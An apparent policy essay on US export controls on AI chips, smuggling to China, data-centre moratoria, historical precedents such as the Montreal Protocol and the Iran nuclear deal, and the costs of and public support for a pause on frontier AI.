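Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent it in another country. Tech Policy Press describes a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an arrangement in Indonesia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring such rentals under export law, but the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access before the bill became law. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing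 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. This limit applies jointly to data centres that share work over a network, so a customer can't legally avoid it by splitting one job among linked sites. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

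The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their operator starts serving Chinese companies. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

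At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, roughly a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The limit should therefore make it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips. But it would be far too high for MIRI's treaty, because the same chips could exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six weeks.

Chinese companies had four years to use the rental route before the government closed it. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, the former White House official Chris McGuire discussed another loophole, for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which the Commerce Department had just closed in a hurry. A gap in the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs was still open, and the November rule narrowed it.

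Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three further measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, making sudden reversals harder. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Its sponsors have softened one provision, so companies could service restricted machines in China, but only with American permission.

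The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden country. The March 2026 version gives the government a year to introduce the requirement and lets it choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that this version asks only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the date could move the chips beforehand. The objection is sound, since much of an inspection's value comes from surprise.

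The chip industry's claim that tracking might be impossible has not held up well. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this". At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Chips are harder to track when a state tampers with them than when the customer is honest, but most smuggling begins with an ordinary sale.

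### What the controls kept from China

Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 per cent. China's share would almost certainly be larger without the controls, since its companies have the money and have repeatedly sought more chips. Epoch AI's figure counts chips by location, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

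Chinese factories have filled only part of the gap. According to the think tank CEPA, Huawei unexpectedly released a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made without EUV machines. Making AI chips in large numbers proved harder. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have added only a tenth to China's estimated stock of 2 million. Kessler had an interest in describing the controls as effective, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

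Smuggling may have supplied more than domestic factories did. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to a million chips had been smuggled by late 2025, equivalent to between 5 and 50 per cent of China's stock. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Researchers infer these numbers from court cases, press investigations and sellers' offers because nobody can count the shipments directly.

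In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), citing NBC. At about $31,000 each, that sum would buy 80,000 H100s. The true number of chips must be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, and the $2.5 billion figure is an allegation. If the lower estimates of the whole trade are right, this one network may still have handled a substantial share of it.

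The controls look quite effective at limiting the quantity of chips. Even a million smuggled chips would be only about 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But 100,000 of them in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run within five months. Smuggling that hardly affects the balance between two countries could therefore be enough to break a treaty that limits training.

The controls also did not reduce the number of chips in the world. When the November 2026 rule came out, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue because so many customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. If she is right, the chips will go to other buyers.

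### Why a short lag does not measure the delay

Chinese and open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI put the lag at four months in May 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute measured four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Chinese and open-weight categories overlap because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models. Critics often treat the short lag as proof that export controls failed. A Lawfare article, for instance, argues that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions.

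The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches a capability. The delay caused by the controls is how much later the follower reaches it than it would have with unrestricted chips, and nobody can observe when that would have been.

A rough calculation suggests how far apart the two figures could be. Suppose that the largest Chinese training runs are smaller than the American ones in proportion to each country's computing power, which makes them about a seventh of the size. The formula for how long a smaller run needs to catch up then gives a lag of

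t = ln(7.2) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly training efficiency gain. The lag would be 22 months if g is 3, about eight and a half months if g is 16, and about six if g is 60. A measured lag of four to seven months is therefore what one would expect from the fastest estimates of catch-up progress, even if the controls had greatly reduced China's supply.

If, as an illustration, China would otherwise have had twice as much computing power, the same formula gives a delay from the controls of about eight, three or two months at the three rates. The calculation ignores differences in talent and data, and the fact that companies in both countries use much of their computing power to serve customers. But it shows that a policy can halve a country's computing power and still delay its models by only a few months.

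The lag between Chinese and American models partly measures how fast Chinese developers can imitate, since they can adopt published methods and distil American models. This makes it even less informative about the effect of export controls. Developers can also keep using older chips, whatever rules apply to new ones. The H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, for example, entered China legally.

The Chinese lag can also shrink because American companies slow down or withdraw models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Anyone comparing publicly available models that week would have found a smaller lag, although no Chinese laboratory had improved anything. If American companies had sped up instead, the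 lag would have grown and the controls would have looked more effective, for reasons unrelated to chips.

Averages can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. In a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same results from them.

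Market share is an even weaker measure of capability, because users may choose a model because it is cheap or because they can run it themselves. The Lawfare article reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that by 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models.

### The dispute over what the controls achieved

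Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are based on an outdated view of how AI advances. During the Cold War, a country's computing power depended almost entirely on its hardware. Today developers can also improve models through better algorithms, better designs and more efficient inference. DeepSeek built a competitive model for far less than its American rivals by managing memory well and using artificially generated data. The think tank adds that countries also compete over how widely people use AI, and small models on ordinary chips may be enough for that.

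Chips still matter despite DeepSeek's success, because a company with more of them can use the same efficient methods to train a better model. Chatham House agrees that the controls appear to limit the computing power of Chinese companies. It recommends instead combining several layers of control, including limits on training computation, restrictions on how people use models, and identity checks on cloud customers. Governments would need to know who has the chips in order to enforce at least the computation limits and the identity checks.

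The more damaging criticism is that American policy has been inconsistent. Under two presidents, the United States drew up a worldwide system that it never enforced, blocked the H20, allowed it again, and later allowed a much faster chip. Allies could not plan around these changes, while China had a reason to build its own chip industry and still had access to some American chips in the meantime. As early as 2022, a member of Congress forwarded to the Bureau of Industry and Security a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace American ones. A treaty that has to last for decades would be exposed to the same kind of political change.

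Defenders of export controls blame the gaps in them and want those gaps closed. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional committee that selling China advanced chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). McGuire found it absurd that Canadians could not use Anthropic's best models in June while loopholes let the chips used to make such models reach China.

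Some defenders also see the controls as preparation for an agreement. They argue that a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a mutual pause, so the United States should give up its advantage only as part of a deal. Opponents reply that an agreement also needs trust, which the controls reduce, especially as neither administration offered to lift them in return for a mutual pause.

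In 2026, Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, which weakens the case that export controls give Washington leverage. China has leverage too. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how China halted rare earth exports in May 2025, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips. The halt affected every country, not just the United States.

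CEPA concludes that export controls offer at best "a temporary head start". Defenders of the controls could accept that description, since the controls are meant to provide a head start. A lead of a few months is useful to a government competing for military advantage, but for someone who fears superintelligence from any country, it helps only if the leader uses the time to slow down or make its systems safer, which the export rules don't require.

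### Pauses on building data centres

A pause on data-centre construction limits where companies can put new chips. Existing data centres keep running, and their owners can replace old chips with faster ones unless the pause also limits their electricity. Most pauses so far have had local aims, such as protecting power supplies, water and land, rather than preventing AI from becoming too powerful.

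Singapore offers the clearest evidence that a pause can move construction elsewhere. In 2019 its government stopped approving new data centres because they used a lot of electricity and the country had little spare land. It began accepting selected projects again in 2022. During the pause, developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in the region. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, but the pause removed the main alternative. Malaysia is now among the five countries for which the United States requires chip licences because of the risk of diversion. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

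A pause on new data centres can take years to have an effect. Around 2021, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centres near Dublin because it feared power shortages. Existing sites and those with earlier contracts kept growing, and data centres' share of Irish electricity use rose from 18 per cent in 2022 to 22 per cent in 2024.

American proposals have become broader. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. By August the debate had reached Texas. A halt there would affect frontier AI more directly than one in Maine because, according to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a site in Texas. But a model can be trained far from its users, so a company blocked in one state could look for land and power in another.

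In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Their reasons include electricity bills, lost jobs and the dangers of AI. Their bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar safeguards. This would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead, as developers did when they moved from Singapore to Johor, at least if they relied on American chips. However, a laboratory with enough chips in existing buildings could keep training throughout the moratorium.

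## What earlier bans on materials and equipment achieved

The closest precedents for a limit on chips are the phase-out of gases that destroy the ozone layer, the controls on nuclear material, and the Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the ozone and nuclear agreements provide some precedent for halting AI development, but cautions that this does not make a halt easy.

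### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of this in 1974.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before there was any treaty on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and that American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growing demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in their use in spray cans. The ban, which covered one use in one country, had therefore delayed the growth of CFC use by less than a decade.

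The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica revived the issue. "The hole changed everything," said Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists, in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The 1987 Montreal Protocol was still a compromise. The United States had asked for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century and got 50 per cent. Developing countries received a ten-year exemption, and the Soviet Union could finish the CFC plants it was building.

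Governments tightened the treaty twice in the next five years. The table shows the schedule alongside the projected amounts of chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. The projections come from NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*

| Agreed | Developed countries | Developing countries | Projected chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 | Exempt for ten years | Keeps rising, more slowly |
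| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 | Keeps rising, more slowly |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 | End CFCs by 2010 | Falls in the long run |

The first version of the ozone treaty would only have delayed the damage. *Environmental, health, and CFC substitution aspects of the ozone depletion issue*, written when the treaty still required a 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), argued that the choice between a partial and a complete phase-out mattered much more than whether the phase-out took five years or ten.

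CFC production fell faster than the original treaty required. UN data in Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs* show that American output was slightly higher in 1989 than in 1986. It then fell by 38 per cent in one year, reached half the 1986 level in 1992, and was almost zero by 1996. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, puts world production at 1.1 million tons in 1986, 43,000 tons in 2005 and 63 tons in 2010.

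### Why governments could tighten the treaty

DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s. All were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available. A worldwide limit would create a market for the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe report that companies expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs, with better profit margins and fewer competitors. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

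DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs in September 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making them. By then it had introduced replacements for the CFCs used in food packaging and in cleaning electronic circuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, but it still warned that air conditioning might have to change if no suitable replacement was found. Within months of the treaty, 15 major producers had also joined to test how toxic the replacements were.

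Historians and economists disagree about whether the treaty caused this progress or merely confirmed it. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned 14 candidate replacements and compared them with patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the replacements rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 per cent under a second method. The rise was gradual, whereas a sudden jump would have suggested that companies had been holding back finished inventions until the treaty.

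Dugoua concludes that a modest but binding first cut made companies innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and so allowed governments to agree to it. However, scientists blamed the ozone hole on CFCs in March 1988, just as the research was getting under way, so companies may have been reacting partly to the prospect of stricter national laws. Consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation, because patents also rose for replacements that consumers never see, but this does not rule out fear of regulation. Even so, Montreal is the best historical case for a partial measure as a first step.

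Trade rules also helped. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says this was meant to stop factories from moving to those countries. The American spray-can ban had no such protection. Developing countries received money and technology, and by 2009 every country had ratified the treaty.

### What the CFC ban left out

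The treaty controlled production but not the CFCs already in refrigerators, foam and landfills. NOAA estimates that emissions of ozone-depleting substances from human activities fell by almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 2022, much less than production did. Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer* gives a fall of more than 99 per cent, but that figure measures consumption. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, estimates that 1.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 alone remained in products and landfills. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, cites studies that found such stocks delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to six years. NOAA expects chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level around 2066.

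Some producers also cheated. After the ban, air measurements revealed about 13,000 tonnes a year of unexplained CFC-11 emissions, which the industry association EFCTC said might be linked to illegal production in China. The cheating was detectable because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where any country can measure it, whereas a hidden training run releases nothing comparable.

Existing stocks and cheating matter more for chips than for CFCs. The unexplained emissions were equal to about 1 per cent of world CFC production in 1986, which is enough to slow the recovery of the ozone layer but not to prevent it. One per cent of the world's AI chips would be more than enough to repeat Grok 4's training run if somebody connected them. A chip can also train one model after another until it fails, while old CFCs do their damage once, as they escape.

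The kind of innovation that rescued the ozone treaty could undermine a limit on chips. Dugoua's argument rests on an old economic theory that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. This helped the ozone treaty because its purpose was to reduce CFC use, but developers could escape a training cap by finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips. DeepSeek's efficient methods may be an early example. A chip treaty would need to steer innovation towards something harmless, such as inference-only chips, and give their manufacturers the kind of commercial interest that DuPont had.

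### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and, as Scher describes the bargain, could use nuclear power in return. Miotti drew on this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for the 2023 draft of a compute cap.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise by accounting for material. Members declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure it and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency's benchmark for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction.

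In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, but so did American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and the fear of provoking neighbours, and nobody can separate their effects.

Some countries got around nuclear restrictions in different ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Pakistan's programme relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

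Iraq is the most worrying example for anyone who wants to inspect data centres. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but they discovered its large secret nuclear weapons programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work had taken place at a site they were already visiting. The IAEA then sought wider powers, and since 1997 countries have been able to accept an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

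Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that chip inspectors would lack. The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics, so a standard the IAEA set decades ago is still useful. Most power stations also run on uranium too weakly enriched for a weapon, which makes it possible to permit one use and forbid the other. Today's AI chips work equally well for the uses a ban would permit and those it would forbid.

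Scher points out other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop AI, and most people already regard nuclear weapons as dangerous. Another difference would favour an AI treaty, but only if governments believed it. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it.

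### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Centrifuges raise the share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. Most of the work comes at the beginning, because there is so much other uranium to remove. Enriching uranium for a power station takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed for a weapon, so a country with a large stock of low-enriched uranium can make a bomb's worth of material quickly.

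The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Breakout time in the table means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich | More than before, many of them faster |
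| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | More than 9,000 kg |
| Highest permitted or actual level | 20 per cent until 2014 | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | About a year | A week or two at most |

Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and tracked uranium from the mines and centrifuge parts from the workshops. A dispute over access to a suspected site could last up to 24 days, while MIRI's draft treaty would allow 24 hours.

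Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, partly because the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and the agreement did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent and had restricted inspectors' access.

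The agreement thus kept Iran roughly a year from a bomb's worth of uranium for about three and a half years. Breakout time then became much shorter than it had been in 2015, because Iran had learned to build better centrifuges. Iran would have kept that knowledge after a return to the agreement. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for about ten bombs, if it enriched the uranium further. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer account for the material.

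Critics of partial measures can rightly say that the nuclear agreement with Iran settled nothing. Its defenders can rightly reply that it worked until the United States abandoned it, and that a change of government in Washington could just as easily have ended a total ban on enrichment, which Iran had refused for years. A full ban on AI chips would be just as vulnerable to such a change.

Negotiators could calculate the time they gained because they knew how much uranium a bomb needs and how fast each centrifuge works. No comparable figures exist for a dangerous AI model, so a breakout time for AI would be far less certain. The Iranian case does support the argument for low limits, because a stock of uranium that was legal for power stations already represented most of the work towards a weapon.

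### The embargo on Soviet computers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris called CoCom. It had 17 members by the end, including Japan and most of NATO. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian technology with military uses, including computers above a certain performance. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors of its own. Decisions had to be unanimous, and each member enforced them under its own laws.

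The Soviet Union fell well behind in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and its factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s. Western analysts in the 1980s estimated that Soviet computers and microelectronics were a few years to more than a decade behind, depending on the product.

The delay that CoCom caused could have been much smaller than the lag these figures describe. Soviet factories made unreliable components, and managers in a planned economy had little reason to risk new methods. The decision to copy IBM also took people and money away from original Soviet designs, some of which were good. No one knows how Soviet computing would have developed without the embargo, so estimates of the embargo's separate effect are largely guesses.

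The embargo did make Western technology hard enough to get that the KGB kept a branch for stealing it. In 1981 and 1982, a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence thousands of documents about what the branch had obtained and what it still wanted. Companies also broke the rules for profit. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale only in 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in it came forward.

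Leaks like these gave the Soviet Union samples to copy and a few valuable machines, but not enough computers for a whole economy. American controls on chips for China have leaked in much the same way.

CoCom also had to keep raising its performance limits for computers, because machines that once counted as strategic became ordinary office equipment that anybody could buy in a shop.

### How AI chips compare

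| | CFCs | Nuclear material | Computers under CoCom | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | About 15 major companies | Few plants, mostly under state control | Many companies in many countries | Almost all from one manufacturer |
| Detection | Measurements of the air | Accounts and inspections, weak against hidden plants | Customs, informants and spies | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
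| Substitutes | Ready for most uses within a decade | Weakly enriched fuel for power stations | Slower legal models and Soviet copies | Inference-only chips, not yet mass-produced |
| Civilian value | Useful, but a small part of product costs | High for power, low for weapons-grade material | High and rising | Very high |
| What a violator needs | Steady production | A fixed amount per bomb | A performance that soon becomes ordinary | Computation that falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year |

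AI chips look easiest to control in the first row. TSMC and ASML are harder to replace than any supplier of CFCs, uranium or Cold War computers was, so governments could stop production of new AI chips faster than in any of the earlier cases.

AI chips, however, have a much larger civilian market than CFCs had. Maxwell and Briscoe call CFCs a billion-dollar-a-year product, while Scher puts the market at about $10 billion. Scher compares this with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares, which exaggerates the gap because share value is not yearly sales. But the yearly revenue that Jefferies thought Nvidia could lose to a single export rule is still several times Scher's estimate for the whole CFC market.

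The last row weakens the comparison most, because the amount of computation a violator needs keeps falling. CoCom is the only earlier case in which the restricted item lost importance in a similar way, and its members responded by lifting controls on the older machines. An AI treaty could not do that if the older machines were enough to train a dangerous model.

The three famous cases can disprove general claims about partial measures, but they cannot give the odds that a chip ban would succeed. People remember them for their dramatic results and forget many agreements that never got beyond a draft. Their outcomes also depended on unplanned events, such as the discovery of the ozone hole, Iraq's defeat and an American election. Still, the Montreal Protocol shows that a partial measure can lead to a full ban within five years, so partial measures do not always use up the will to go further.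 The American spray-can ban and the Iran agreement show that partial measures do not automatically lead to full bans.

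## Costs, public opinion and the positions of governments

AI chips bring in far more revenue than CFCs did, so a government that wanted to limit the chips would face much stronger opposition from industry and would need public support that lasted for years.

### What a halt would cost

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. At that pace, data-centre sales would reach about $430 billion a year, a little under 0.4 per cent of the world's economic output. This figure excludes other chip designers' sales and spending on the buildings and power equipment that data centres need.

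Nvidia now sells to many companies besides the technology giants. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year.

A halt would cost the world less in lost chip production than this revenue of $430 billion a year, because factories and engineers could do other work and investors could put their money elsewhere. But the world would also lose whatever people would have gained from running more AI and building better models. That loss is much harder to estimate and could be far larger.

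Long-term contracts would make a sudden halt more expensive. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory. About $203 billion falls due in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. A government that stopped production that year would have to decide who pays the memory manufacturers. Under the hardwired pause, Nvidia could use some of the memory in inference-only chips, provided those chips did not have built-in weights.

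Going without new models costs much less at first than losing the use of existing ones. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* expected current models to keep serving customers during a pause in development. One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, foresaw no "material slowdown" in growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just passed $11.5 billion, and the company had reportedly made a profit for the second quarter in a row. However, these forecasts are about a pause in training, probably a short one. Over ten years, customers would go without many improvements they now expect.

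| Measure | New frontier models | Services that use today's models | Sales of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | None above the limit | Can keep growing | Continue, with less demand for training |
| Supply ban | Possible on existing chips | Limited by a fixed stock that gradually wears out | Stop |
| Hardwired pause | None for about ten years | Can grow on inference-only chips | Shift to inference-only chips |
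| Shutdown of all large clusters | None | Mostly stop | Mostly stop |

Under a supply ban alone, customers would soon compete for a fixed amount of inference, but laboratories could keep training new models for as long as they could afford to take chips away from those customers. A training cap, by contrast, stops new models without restricting existing services.

### How investors reacted to talk of a slowdown

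On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft voiced similar concerns. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent. Shares in SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11 per cent.

A fall in a share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they think it would do. If a worldwide halt would destroy 80 per cent of Nvidia's value, a 3 per cent fall would mean that investors had raised their estimate of its probability by about 4 percentage points. This calculation is rough because other factors may also have affected share prices. Intel fell twice as far as Nvidia although it sells far fewer AI chips, which suggests general nervousness. OpenAI had also said that it would not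 list its shares that year, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of what happened to AI development. President Trump had rejected a slowdown before the American markets opened.

Nvidia and its suppliers did not prepare for a halt after the sell-off. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose by $111 billion in the quarter when it happened, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected sales of about $130 billion in the next quarter. That forecast assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

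### What the polls asked

In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Other polls came closer to asking about a ban. Politico commissioned one from the research firm Public First, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. The polling firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill, which is separate from the data-centre moratorium Sanders proposed in March, would ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. The table adds two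 earlier surveys, one by Fox News and one from the *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
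| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Whether to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | Whether to pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |

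None of these questions mentions a treaty, a ban on chips or a limit on the size of training runs. Nor do they mention what a ban would involve, such as foreign inspectors in American data centres or higher prices for computing. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might want anything from better testing to a complete stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

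Support also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Data for Progress published its result a day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Public First did its interviews the following week and found support for a pause 20 percentage points lower, even though that warning and Amodei's essay were in the news. The two firms surveyed different groups, but the choices they offered probably explain much of the gap. Public First set the pause against the benefits of continuing, while Data for Progress asked only whether people supported the bill.

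The Future of Life Institute's survey has a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least a third must therefore have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the first policy allows. These people seem to want caution in general but not to have settled on a particular policy.

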